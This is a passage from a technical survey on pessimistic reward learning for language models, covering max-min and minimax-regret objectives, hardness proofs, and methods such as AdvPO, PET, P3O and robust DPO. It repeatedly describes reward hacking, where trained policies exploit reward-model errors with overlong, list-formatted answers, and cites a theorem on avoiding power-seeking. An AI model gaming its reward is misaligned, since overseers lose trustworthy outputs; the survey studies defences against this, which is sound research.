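A policy's value, $r\cdot d$, is linear in the visit frequencies as well as in the reward. Suppose the plausible rewards also form a polytope, $Ar \le b$, and let $d_{\text{ref}}$ be the visit frequencies of the reference policy. By linear-programming duality,

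$$\min_{Ar\le b} r\cdot(d-d_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \max_{y\ge0}\,\{-b\cdot y \,:\, A^\top y = d_{\text{ref}}-d\}.$$

The inner step is now a maximization too, so it merges with the outer one:

$$\max_{d,\,y}\; -b\cdot y \quad\text{subject to}\quad A^\top y = d_{\text{ref}}-d,\;\; y\ge0,\;\; d \text{ satisfies the equations above.}$$

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes this method without the reference term, which only subtracts a fixed vector. The same steps give a convex program when the plausible rewards form a convex set, such as the likelihood set for linear rewards. In 2006, Xu and Mannor used linear programming to compute every efficient trade-off between a policy's performance under the estimated reward and its worst-case performance.

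For a short list of rewards, each candidate adds one constraint. In the example with three rewards, let $x$ be the probability of the ornate answer and $1-x$ that of the plain one. The program is

$$\max_{x,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad t\le 1+2x,\quad t\le 0.8+0.7x,\quad t\le 1.2-2.2x,\quad 0\le x\le1.$$

Its solution is $x = 4/29 \approx 0.14$ and $t\approx0.90$, the mixture that slightly outperformed always giving the plain answer.

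The program also handles dependence between prompts, which a separate search for each prompt would miss. In an example from Grand-Clément, the rewards in two states, which could be two prompts, both depend on the same unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1.

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | $1-t$ | $-1$ |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | $2t-1$ |

If only prompt 2 ever occurs, the cautious policy always gives the first answer, because the second could score −1. If both prompts are equally common, always giving the first answer to prompt 2 guarantees an average reward of 0. Giving the second answer to prompt 2 half the time raises the guarantee to 0.25, because a high $t$ lowers the reward on prompt 1 but raises it on prompt 2.

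The program is fast relative to the size of the table, but the table can be enormous. For a language model, each state is the text so far. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. The table also grows exponentially if people's judgments of whole trajectories do not break down into steps, because each state must then record the history.

### Regret against the best policy for each reward

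The max-min rule subtracts the value of one fixed reference policy. Minimax regret instead subtracts the value of whichever policy is best for the reward in question, and chooses the policy with the smallest worst loss:

$$\min_d\;\max_{r}\;\Big[\max_{d'} r\cdot d' - r\cdot d\Big].$$

Minimax regret can lead to a very different policy from the max-min rule. In the example with three rewards, the regret is $2(1-x)$ under $r_1$, $0.7(1-x)$ under $r_2$ and $2.2x$ under $r_3$. The largest regret is minimized at $x\approx0.48$, so minimax regret gives the ornate answer about 48% of the time, compared with 14% under the max-min rule. This reduces the largest regret from 1.72 to 1.05, but it also reduces the guaranteed value from 0.90 to 0.15.

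Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer regret because it penalizes a policy under a given reward only if another policy would have done better under that reward. But this comparison makes the computation harder, because the best achievable value, $\max_{d'} r\cdot d'$, is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex in $r$. Convex functions are easy to minimize, but the adversary maximizes this one. The maximum lies at a corner of the reward polytope, which may have exponentially many corners.

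Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard. A short example based on Max-Cut illustrates the difficulty, even for linear rewards. Each vertex $i$ of a graph with $m$ edges is a feature whose weight $w_i$ can be anything from −1 to 1. Each edge $(i, j)$ is a prompt for which the policy chooses between a response with feature $i$ and one with feature $j$, and all prompts are equally likely.

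A policy that chooses at random earns $(w_i+w_j)/2$, while the better response earns $\max(w_i,w_j)$, so the regret is $|w_i-w_j|/2$. The average regret over prompts is convex in the weights, so it reaches its maximum when every weight is 1 or −1. The average regret is then the share of edges whose ends have opposite signs, so its largest value is the size of the largest cut divided by the number of edges, $m$. For a triangle, this is $2/3$.

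No policy has a smaller worst-case regret than the random policy. For any policy, the regrets at $w$ and $-w$ add to twice the random policy's regret, so at least one of them is as large as the random policy's. The minimax regret therefore gives the value of the largest cut. The max-min rule avoids this difficulty on the same prompts because a policy's worst value relative to a fixed reference is the minimum of a linear function over a box.

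Regan and Boutilier compute regret by alternating between two problems. A linear program produces a policy that does well against the rewards found so far. A mixed-integer program, with one yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair, then finds the reward with the largest regret for that policy. They report that the method needs few rounds but that each can take a lot of computation. Dropping the yes-or-no requirement makes the method faster and gave results close to the optimum in their tests, but it can understate the worst loss.

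Other methods list every policy that is optimal for at least one plausible reward. The algorithm in Oh and Kim's *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2011) finds these policies in time proportional to their number times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. However, Regan and Boutilier say in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* that there are generally too many such policies for listing them to help much with exact regret computation.

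### OLIVE and the joint search over values and policies

Optimistic exploration has a similar problem, because it also maximizes over the unknown quantities and the policy together. OLIVE is an online algorithm, so it collects new data as it learns. In each round it finds the value function and policy with the highest predicted return that satisfy constraints from earlier data, then tries that policy. Each constraint requires the average Bellman error on an earlier dataset to be close to zero, counting only the logged actions that the policy would also have taken.

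Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, proved that this search is NP-hard even with tabular classes, where each state can have any value between 0 and 1 and the policy can take any action in it. They encode 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold:

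1. Each variable has two end states, one for "true" and one for "false". The data show only that their values add up to 1, because the recorded visits chose between the two at random.
2. Each clause has a state with seven actions, one for each combination of truth values that satisfies it. An action leads with equal probability to the three end states that match its combination.
3. An action called "solve" leads from the start to a random clause.

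The highest return consistent with the data is 1 only if every clause has an action whose three end states are all worth 1. Since the values of a variable's two end states add up to 1, these values describe a single assignment that satisfies the formula. The highest return is therefore below 1 if no satisfying assignment exists.

With tabular classes, the standard oracles for classification, least squares and linear programming run in polynomial time. If OLIVE could be implemented with only polynomially many calls to these oracles, it would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, so OLIVE is not oracle-efficient unless P = NP. In the earlier Max-Cut construction for neural rewards, by contrast, the regression oracle had to solve an NP-hard problem.

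The hardness comes from searching over values and policies together. If the policy is fixed, OLIVE's constraints are linear in the values, and finding the highest return is a linear program. Dann and colleagues' VALOR algorithm optimizes policies and values separately and is oracle-efficient when transitions between the underlying states are deterministic. At the time, OLIVE was the only algorithm known to need only a polynomial amount of data when transitions are random.

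The result does not extend to the max-min rule. If the learner knows the transitions in this construction, the cautious value is $1/2$ for every formula. The learner can guarantee $1/2$ by choosing an action that leads to one variable's two end states with equal probability. An adversary can prevent a higher return by assigning $1/2$ to every end state.

### Subtracting a baseline when the dynamics are uncertain

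In robotics and many other applications, the learner does not know the transition probabilities exactly. Visit frequencies then depend on the adversary's choice, and a policy's value is no longer linear in the unknowns. If the adversary chooses the transitions for each state and action independently, the uncertainty is called rectangular. For standard rectangular sets, working backwards through the states still gives the best worst-case policy in polynomial time.

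Subtracting a baseline policy's return removes this advantage. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P}\;\big[J(\pi;P)-J(\pi_B;P)\big],$$

where $\pi_B$ is the policy now in use. They state that the inner minimization is NP-hard even for a fixed $\pi$ and rectangular uncertainty. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the 2016 proof covered only a restricted set of policies, and they prove the result without that restriction.

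Engelen and colleagues give a small example of what goes wrong. An action leads to a dead end with an unknown probability $x$, and otherwise to a goal. One policy can return from the dead end and try again, but the other cannot. With discounting, their values are

$$\frac{1-x}{1-x/4} \quad\text{and}\quad 1-x.$$

The difference is zero at $x=0$ and at $x=1$, but it reaches 0.072 at $x\approx0.54$, so checking only the two extremes would miss the worst case. In larger problems, the two policies can depend on many of the same unknown transitions in different ways, and the adversary has to balance all of these effects. With uncertain rewards and known transitions, the difference $r\cdot(d-d_{\text{ref}})$ stays linear in $r$, so subtracting a baseline adds no difficulty.

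The problem becomes easy again if the learner knows the transitions for every action the baseline takes, because the baseline's return is then a constant. Petrik and colleagues use this in an approximate algorithm that treats those transitions as known, reasoning that the baseline often generated the data. Similarly, in preference learning, if the reference policy produced the recorded trajectories, the learner can average a candidate reward over them without knowing the transitions.

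One could also compare the new policy's lowest possible return with the baseline's highest possible return. This comparison is easier to compute, but it can assume different transitions for the two policies. Petrik and colleagues note that even the baseline can fail this test.

### Recent results on robust decision processes

Searching over policies may be hard even when the worst case for each policy is trivial to compute. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, studies problems with only two candidate sets of transition probabilities, so a policy's worst case is the larger of its costs under the two sets.

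Li's first proof uses the Partition problem, which is to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each step the policy chooses left or right. Under one set of transitions, it receives the next number on the list as reward if it goes left, and under the other, if it goes right. The worst-case total reward is half the sum of the list only if the choices split the numbers into groups with equal sums.

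A policy that flipped a coin at each step would reach this total immediately, so Li adds a second choice and a penalty that only deterministic choices can avoid. The problem is therefore also NP-hard for randomized policies that are Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the current state and step. Li also constructs an example with a suboptimal local minimum, where gradient methods can get stuck. With two candidate rewards, the linear program has only two constraints on the worst-case value.

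For more general sets of transitions, evaluating a single policy can also be hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recounts an older proof that finding the worst transitions in a polytope is NP-hard even when there is only one action, and so only one possible policy.

Minimax regret is also hard to optimize when transitions are uncertain. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) encodes 3-SAT with one decision process for each clause. The policy's action in each variable's state sets that variable to true or false, and a policy has zero regret in every process only if the resulting assignment satisfies every clause. Engelen and colleagues prove hardness for randomized policies without memory, even under rectangular uncertainty.

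Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard when rewards and transitions are jointly uncertain, even if the uncertainty at each state forms a separate polytope. OpenAI's ChatGPT found the proof. The next states are the vertices of a graph. The adversary chooses a distribution $x$ over them, and the reward for reaching vertex $j$ is minus the total probability of its neighbors. The expected reward is the sum of each vertex's probability times its reward, so it is quadratic in $x$. Its minimum is $-1+1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the size of the largest clique (a group of vertices that are all connected to one another), which is NP-hard to find. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state.

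| Source | What is uncertain | Policies allowed | What is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Transitions, with two candidates | Markovian, deterministic or randomized | Finding the best policy |
| *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* | Transitions in a general polytope | One fixed policy | Evaluating it |
| *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* | Transitions, with a finite list of candidates | One action chosen per state | Minimizing regret |
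| Engelen and colleagues | Transitions, independently for each state and action | Two fixed policies, or any randomized policy without memory | Comparing the two, or minimizing regret |
| Grand-Clément | Rewards and transitions together | One fixed policy | Evaluating it |

None of these results shows that the max-min search is hard when only the rewards are uncertain. Language models fall into this easier case because their transitions are known.

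### Exchanging max and min for language models

Under the usual KL penalty for moving away from a starting policy $\pi_0$, with coefficient $\beta$, the best policy for a known reward has a closed form. For each prompt $x$ and response $y$,

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)}, \qquad Z_r(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Its penalized value is the average of $\beta\log Z_r(x)$ over prompts. If the learner could exchange the max and the min, the whole problem would become

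$$\min_{r}\;\Big[\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log Z_r(x) - J(\mu_{\text{ref}};r)\Big],$$

which no longer contains a policy. The expression in brackets is convex in $r$, and the closed form turns the minimizing reward into the cautious policy. Grand-Clément uses a similar formula, in an exercise, to find a convex program for decision processes with uncertain transitions.

The exchange is valid if the set of plausible rewards is convex, closed and bounded. Without convexity it can fail, as it does for the three rewards. Suppose $\pi_0$ gives the ornate and plain answers equally often and $\beta=1$. Minimizing over the three rewards selects $r_3$, with a value of 0.61, and the closed form then yields a policy that gives the ornate answer 10% of the time. But the worst reward for that policy is $r_2$, under which its penalized value is only 0.50. The max-min policy gives the ornate answer 14% of the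 time and guarantees a penalized value of 0.60.

Mixtures of rewards solve this problem. A blend of 13% $r_2$ and 87% $r_3$ has a value of 0.60, and the closed form for this blend gives the ornate answer 14% of the time. Allowing such blends does not make the max-min rule more cautious, because every reward in them is already in the version space. A policy's value under a blend is the weighted average of its values under those rewards, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Penalized fits, by contrast, can mix in rewards from outside the version space.

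A learner who can solve the inner minimization can find the right blend with the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard algorithm for convex problems:

1. Start with any plausible reward, such as the best fit.
2. Use the closed form to compute the policy for the current blend.
3. Find the worst plausible reward for that policy.
4. Add this reward to the blend with a weight that shrinks over the rounds, and return to step 2.

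After $T$ rounds, the best policy found is within order $1/T$ of the max-min value, compared with order $1/\sqrt T$ for PSPI's updates. A smaller $\beta$ requires more rounds. The difference between a policy's penalized value under the current blend and under its worst reward bounds the remaining error, so the learner can stop once this difference is small enough. The outer search therefore requires only a moderate number of inner minimizations, but each one can be NP-hard for a neural reward model.

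The closed form is also hard to use exactly. Computing $Z_r(x)$ means summing over every possible response, so developers usually train a policy network to approximate $\pi_r$, with no guarantee that training finds the best one. Even with a known reward, the best response can be hard to find. If the prompt is a logical formula and the reward is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for anything else, finding a response with reward 1 means solving the formula. This difficulty does not depend on uncertainty about the reward, so ordinary RLHF has it too.

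## How close do practical methods come to the true worst reward?

No one seems to have measured how close practical methods come to the true worst reward for a language model. The papers that propose these methods test the final policy, which does not show how well the search for the worst reward worked. The best evidence comes from small classification problems that researchers can solve exactly. In one, 1,100 models fitted in the ordinary way revealed less than half of the disagreement that an exact search found.

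The set a method searches determines whether its approximate answer is too high or too low. Any reward in the version space gives the policy a value at or above the true minimum, so a search that covers only part of the version space can only overstate the minimum. An exact search over a larger set that contains the version space can only understate it. Overstating is more dangerous because the answer is then not a valid lower bound.

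### Ensembles

The simplest substitute is an ensemble of a few reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. If every member fits the data well enough to belong to the version space, the lowest value any member assigns to a policy is at or above the true minimum.

The lowest value in an ensemble of reward models can be far above the true worst case. Suppose a reward has 100 weights, and the ensemble members scatter around the best fit in a normal distribution that matches the uncertainty in the data. The lowest value that five members give a policy is then, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. With 100 members it is 2.5 below, and with 1,000 it is 3.2. The lowest value in the joint 95% ellipsoid is 11.2 standard deviations below the mean, and an ensemble would need about $3\times10^{28}$ members before we would expect one that low. Each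 member is typically about ten standard deviations from the best fit, but in a random direction, so only about one of those ten affects the value of any particular policy.

Suppose a policy is chosen before the ensemble is trained. If the true reward behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the five members, it gives that policy a lower value than all five do only one time in six. This no longer holds once the policy is trained against the ensemble. Five rewards with 100 weights each differ along at most four directions and agree along the other 96. The ensemble doesn't penalize the policy for moving in those 96 directions, however uncertain the reward is there.

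*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles in a setting where a "gold" reward model stands in for human judgment. With best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, scoring each response by the lowest score any ensemble member gave it prevented any visible overoptimization. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. They also helped with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but eliminating overoptimization there also required a small KL penalty, possibly because PPO can find responses that every member overrates.

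Taking the lowest score separately for each response can also make the estimate of a policy's minimum value too low. In the triangle example, this happens even if every member of the ensemble gives the policy its true minimum value.

*Viper* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2023) uses the minimum of an ensemble in offline reinforcement learning and fits each member to data with added random noise. More noise spreads the members further apart. In the example above, the noise would have to be nearly ten times as large for five members to reach 11 standard deviations, and almost every member would then fit the real data too poorly to belong to the version space.

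### AdvPO: an exact search of the last layer

In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) start from the max-min objective over all the network's weights and call its inner minimization "intractable". Their method, AdvPO, therefore freezes all but the last layer and searches an ellipsoid of last-layer weights. The lowest value in that ellipsoid has the closed form given earlier for linear rewards, so AdvPO solves this smaller problem exactly, apart from sampling error.

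This exact solution can still be far above the true minimum. In the anecdote-and-statistic example, freezing the hidden unit at $w=(1,1)$ leaves only one output weight free, and the search misses the true minimum by as much as linearizing the network did. An ensemble would probably do better here. Each training run from random starting weights has a 50% chance of giving the two features opposite signs, so at least one of five runs does so 97% of the time. But with 100 features and a single best combination of signs, both methods would almost certainly miss that combination.

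The shape of AdvPO's ellipsoid can introduce another error. Its matrix adds up the last-layer vectors of the preferred and rejected responses separately, although comparisons provide information only about their differences. Suppose all the responses in 100 pairs are polite. The comparisons then provide no information about the value of politeness, but the matrix is built as if it had been measured 200 times. If we ignore other features and set the regularization to 1, the penalty for a policy that stops being polite is about 14 times smaller than with a matrix built from differences.

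Zhang and colleagues checked whether their last-layer uncertainty estimate tracks reward errors. They used a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model to label data for fitting a 7-billion-parameter one, and recorded responses every ten steps of PPO training. As the fitted reward rose above the gold reward, the uncertainty estimate generally rose too. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the error less well, particularly on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize. Using five models did not fix this.

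They also trained policies on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human annotators compare the responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which AdvPO's response was better, tied or worse. HH is a dataset of conversations with an assistant.

| AdvPO compared with | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
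| The same uncertainty, subtracted per response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three smaller models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |

On TL;DR, AdvPO's lead over PPO falls from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses the reference responses, so much of the improvement may come from those responses rather than from pessimism. The third row is consistent with the theory that separate penalties are too cautious, and Zhang and colleagues also prove this for their objective.

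### PET: gradient descent through the whole network

The method in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, called PET, searches the weights of the whole reward network. It starts from the fitted reward and repeats three steps:

1. Generate several responses to each prompt and select the one that the current reward scores highest.
2. Compute the score of the selected response minus that of a reference response, and add a penalty for fitting the comparisons poorly.
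3. Change the reward's weights by gradient descent to reduce this total.

The paper argues that PET's final reward is approximately the most pessimistic of the rewards that fit the data equally well. This is correct if gradient descent finds the global minimum. As evidence, the paper reports that the final reward's prediction loss is as low as the original fit's. But a low loss only shows that the reward is plausible, not that it is the worst plausible one. Gradient descent can stop far above the minimum, as it did in the anecdote-and-statistic example. If the final reward is in the version space, the value it gives the policy is at or above the true minimum.

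PET can then keep this reward fixed and train a new policy against it with PPO. The new policy may have a different worst reward, and the paper's guarantee covers only best-of-$n$ policies. In the experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts, and a larger language model compared its summaries with human ones. The table gives the share of comparisons that the smaller model won, with its KL divergence from the reference policy in parentheses.

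| Reward used for PPO | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| After PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, PET raised the win rate from 7.2% to 40.8%, which is strong evidence that the search lowered the scores PPO had been exploiting. But PET's best result was almost the same as that of ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET scored 98.3, against 95.0 for the best alternative. A later version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that the ordinary reward favored long responses and that PET largely removed this bias.

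### Pessimistic preference optimization

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) begins with a version space much like FREEHAND's, except that it contains functions that give the probability that one response beats another. Its algorithm, P3O, trains a policy to win these comparisons against an opponent policy under the worst plausible function. A variant, PRPO, uses Bradley–Terry rewards.

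The practical algorithm replaces the exact problem's version space with a penalty for moving away from the fitted model, and it takes gradient steps that aren't guaranteed to reach the minimum. It also replaces part of the objective with a simpler expression that Gupta and colleagues prove is an upper bound, so even minimizing the simplified objective exactly could overstate the worst-case value.

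Gupta and colleagues also solved a tiny example with three possible outputs by brute force, searching over the policy, the opponent and the version space. They used it to compare exact objectives with one another, though they could also have used it to measure the error of the gradient method. A similar example motivates restricting the opponent. In it, the first output always beats the second, and nobody has compared the third with either. The exact worst-case policy then gives the third output half the time, which protects against an opponent that always gives that output. Gupta and colleagues prevent this by restricting the opponent to outputs that the data cover.

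Policies trained with P3O and PRPO kept their quality during long training on summarization and on conversations with an assistant, as judged by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the conversations, policies trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without pessimism, wrote responses 40–50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO and formatted nearly all of them as lists. On summarization, REINFORCE also produced overly long text, even though its policy stayed closer to the reference policy in KL divergence than the P3O and PRPO policies, so a small KL divergence is not a reliable sign that a policy has avoided reward hacking.

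### Robust DPO and penalties for unfamiliar responses

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, search a larger set of rewards than necessary. They build an ellipsoid from the numbers of comparisons between responses and enclose it in a box, which gives each response its own interval. The worst reward in the box takes the bottom of every interval, so the method only has to subtract a separate amount from each score. If the ellipsoid contains the true reward, the result is a valid lower bound, but it can be much too low. For example, if the original set is a sphere and the policy chooses evenly among 100 responses, the box subtracts ten times as much as the sphere. The theorem that sets the ellipsoid's size also contains an unspecified constant.

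In a small simulated world, the method earned an average return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It also violated constraints 73% less often. The language-model experiment reweighted responses by a separate score for how ambiguous a comparison was, rather than using the intervals, and accuracy at predicting preferences stayed at 0.58.

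*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes unfamiliar responses instead of searching for a worst reward. It adapts random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of another, randomly initialized network on familiar data. The prediction error tends to be larger on unfamiliar responses, and the method subtracts it from the reward in best-of-$n$ sampling. The paper proves that this gives a form of pessimism in simplified linear and two-layer models with idealized training, but states explicitly that these are not realistic models of language. Nothing guarantees that the penalty equals the gap between the learned reward and the worst plausible reward, so the penalized reward could be above or below that worst reward.

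### What exact searches found

Researchers who study predictive multiplicity ask how much predictions can differ between models that are about equally accurate. They call the set of such models the Rashomon set, which is another name for a version space. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses mixed-integer programming to search this set exactly when the models are linear classifiers. A mixed-integer solver divides the problem into cases and rules out those that cannot contain the best answer. Even if it stops early, it returns upper and lower bounds on the optimal value, which gradient training does not.

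They measured disagreement in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that a single alternative model changes. It resembles the inner minimization for a policy because one model must account for all the changes. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one model in the set, with a separate search for each person. This is similar to taking the worst score for each response separately.

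One study using rearrest data allowed an error rate up to one percentage point above that of the best classifier. For comparison, it also fitted 1,100 classifiers by logistic regression with different penalties on the weights. This revealed much less disagreement than the exact search did, because changing the penalties produces only a few of the possible classifiers.

Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, tested a heuristic that searches directly for classifiers that disagree. For each data point, it solves a convex problem to find an accurate classifier that changes that point's prediction. On synthetic data with two features, its results were within about 10% of those from the exact search.

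| Problem and measure | Heuristic | Exact search |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat arrests, discrepancy | 7% | 17% |
| Repeat arrests, ambiguity | 10% | 44% |
| Synthetic data, ambiguity with 3 points of slack | 26% | 28% |
| Synthetic data, ambiguity with 5 points of slack | 36% | 38% |
| Synthetic data, ambiguity with 9 points of slack | 51% | 56% |

The results suggest that directing the search at the objective matters more than collecting many models, which favors AdvPO, PET and P3O over ordinary ensembles. But the synthetic problem is very easy, and the heuristic used on it solves convex problems, whereas the corresponding problems for neural networks are not convex. Ali and colleagues' methods were up to 10,000 times faster than exact search, which had produced no results after several hours on their two real datasets. Directed methods can also give very different results. On one of those datasets,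 a quicker heuristic found 12% ambiguity, while the one that searches separately for each data point found 50%.

Bounds that are easy to compute can be loose. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy is at most twice the best classifier's error rate plus the slack. For the arrest data, this bound is about 66%, nearly four times the exact value of 17%.

Exact search also works for some other small models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that, for sparse decision trees, one heuristic recovers nearly the whole set of trees found by exact enumeration, though such methods cannot prove that the set they find is complete. For neural networks, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that computing the exact set is generally intractable, and that retraining finds only the models its training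 procedures can reach.

The closest equivalent of the inner minimization for neural networks is adversarial weight perturbation, which changes a trained network's weights to move one prediction as far as possible while keeping the loss within a limit. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) finds that this method reveals much more disagreement than earlier methods do and takes less computation than sampling models, but notes that it may still underestimate the true amount.

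### What good policies show about the search

A good final policy shows that training did not badly exploit errors in the reward, but a poor search can also produce a good policy. In the example with three rewards, a search that misses $r_3$ makes the ornate answer look safe, and if $r_1$ is the true reward, that answer scores higher than the max-min choice. The mistake does harm only if the true reward resembles the one the search missed.

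Tuning can also hide a poor search. AdvPO, PET and P3O each have a coefficient that controls the strength of their pessimism. If a search finds only half of the possible drop in value, doubling the penalty could produce the same policy as an exact search. Gupta and colleagues tuned every method in their main comparison for the best evaluation results, so we can't tell from those results how much of a method's performance comes from its search and how much from the choice of coefficient.

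Experiments with a gold reward allow a more direct test, which compares the lowest value the method found for its final policy with that policy's value under the gold reward, both measured relative to the reference policy. If the method's value is higher, its lower bound has failed, either because the version space excludes the gold reward or because the search missed a worse reward within it. A lower value would not prove that the search succeeded, since the version space may be very large.

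Researchers could also rank searches without knowing the exact worst-case value. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) points out that every estimate from a subset of near-optimal models is too low, so the method that finds the most disagreement is the most accurate. Likewise, for a fixed policy, dataset and radius, the best search finds the lowest value among rewards that fit the data well enough. None of the experiments with AdvPO, PET, P3O or robust DPO described here makes that comparison.

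## Would solving the problem exactly be worth it?

An exact solution would give the max-min rule a valid lower bound on every policy's value, which heuristic searches cannot guarantee. How useful the bound is depends on the reward class. If the class contains almost every reward function, the bound is so low that the cautious policy stays close to the data. Some algorithms also achieve a weaker guarantee from a single ordinary fit, without searching a version space.

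### When the exact answer is to stay with the data

Consider a prompt whose responses nobody compared, where the reward class lets each response have any score from 0 to 1. If a policy moves a share $q$ of its probability from the reference policy's responses to others, the adversary can give the added responses 0 and the removed ones 1, so the policy's worst value relative to the reference is $-q$. The reference policy's own value is 0, so we know without a solver that the max-min rule returns the reference policy.

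Comparisons help only near the data. The number of comparisons FREEHAND requires grows with the square of its coverage coefficient $C$. When the class contains every function, $C^2$ can grow in proportion to the largest probability ratio between the comparator and the data. Zhan and colleagues show that these ratios can multiply from step to step. If a comparator doubles the probability of every token in a 500-token response, the ratio is $2^{500}$, or about $3\times10^{150}$. Jiang and Xie note that the product stays moderate over $H$ steps only if each step's ratio is within about $1/H$ of 1. For 500 tokens, that means raising each token's probability by at most about 0.2%.

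More computation would not remove this limit. Zhan and colleagues prove that every learner's worst-case error depends on the trajectory ratio in nearly the same way as FREEHAND's bound does. For ordinary offline reinforcement learning, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a similar result: if the data do not cover the best policy at all, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that generated them. A learner may still improve on that policy in a particular problem if the data cover a better one.

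*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves a "no free lunch" theorem for large sets of rewards. A policy's loss is measured as a share of the gap in value between the best and worst policies. Reversing a reward swaps the best and worst policies, so a policy that loses 30% under one reward loses 70% under its reverse. If the set contains both a reward and its reverse, every policy loses at least half in the worst case. Any set that lets each state's reward vary independently over an interval contains such a pair.

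Preference data rule out many reversals. If annotators prefer the plain answer to the standard one 73 times out of 100, a reward that strongly favors the standard answer no longer fits the data. Turner's theorem then applies only to choices that the comparisons leave open.

New information can settle those choices when optimization cannot. In Turner's analysis, a supervisor replaces the policy with the optimal one after $t$ steps. If the policy can always return to its starting state within $k$ further steps, the largest possible loss is $1-\gamma^{t+k}$, which is about 10% for $\gamma=0.99$ and $t+k=10$. But if the first choice is irreversible, the loss can still reach 100%.

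In the example with an anecdote and a statistic, an exact search would reveal that the policy's reward could be 0 instead of 4. Ten new comparisons with the standard response would largely settle which value is correct. A response with both features wins 98% of such comparisons if its reward is 4 and half of them if it is 0. A learner who requires at least nine wins before accepting the higher value would be wrong about 1% of the time in either case.

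### When the reward class is informative

The exact worst case can be much more useful if the class of rewards is restricted. Suppose the reward depends only on whether a response cites a source, and half of the reference policy's responses do. The comparator always gives the same response, which cites a source and which the reference policy produces one time in a million. Both responses in each recorded pair come from the reference policy.

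$C^2$ is about 500,000 if the class contains every function, but 0.5 if it contains only rewards of this simple form, because comparisons of other responses then show what a source is worth. A learner using the simple class therefore needs about a millionth as many comparisons, even before counting the difference in class size.

Neural reward models can generalize in this way too, but if a network can memorize its comparisons and give arbitrary scores elsewhere, its coefficient $C$ is closer to the unrestricted class's. Nobody seems to have measured $C$ for the class of a large reward model, so it is unclear how informative the exact worst case over that class would be.

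### What each kind of search error costs

Suppose that a search reports $v^-(\pi)+e(\pi)$ for each policy, where $v^-(\pi)$ is the true worst value and $e(\pi)$ is the search's error. If $\hat\pi$ maximizes the reported number, the earlier lower-bound argument gives

$$v(\pi_c)-v(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[v(\pi_c)-v^-(\pi_c)\big] + e(\hat\pi) - e(\pi_c).$$

The bracket is the guarantee for an exact solution. An error that is the same for every policy cancels, so it does no harm.

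A search that stops above the minimum has a positive error. The harm then comes from $e(\hat\pi)$, the error at the chosen policy, as in training against the best-fit reward. In the anecdote-and-statistic example, a learner who trusts the value of 3.2 that descent finds and gives up a known reward of 2 loses 2 if the two features cancel out.

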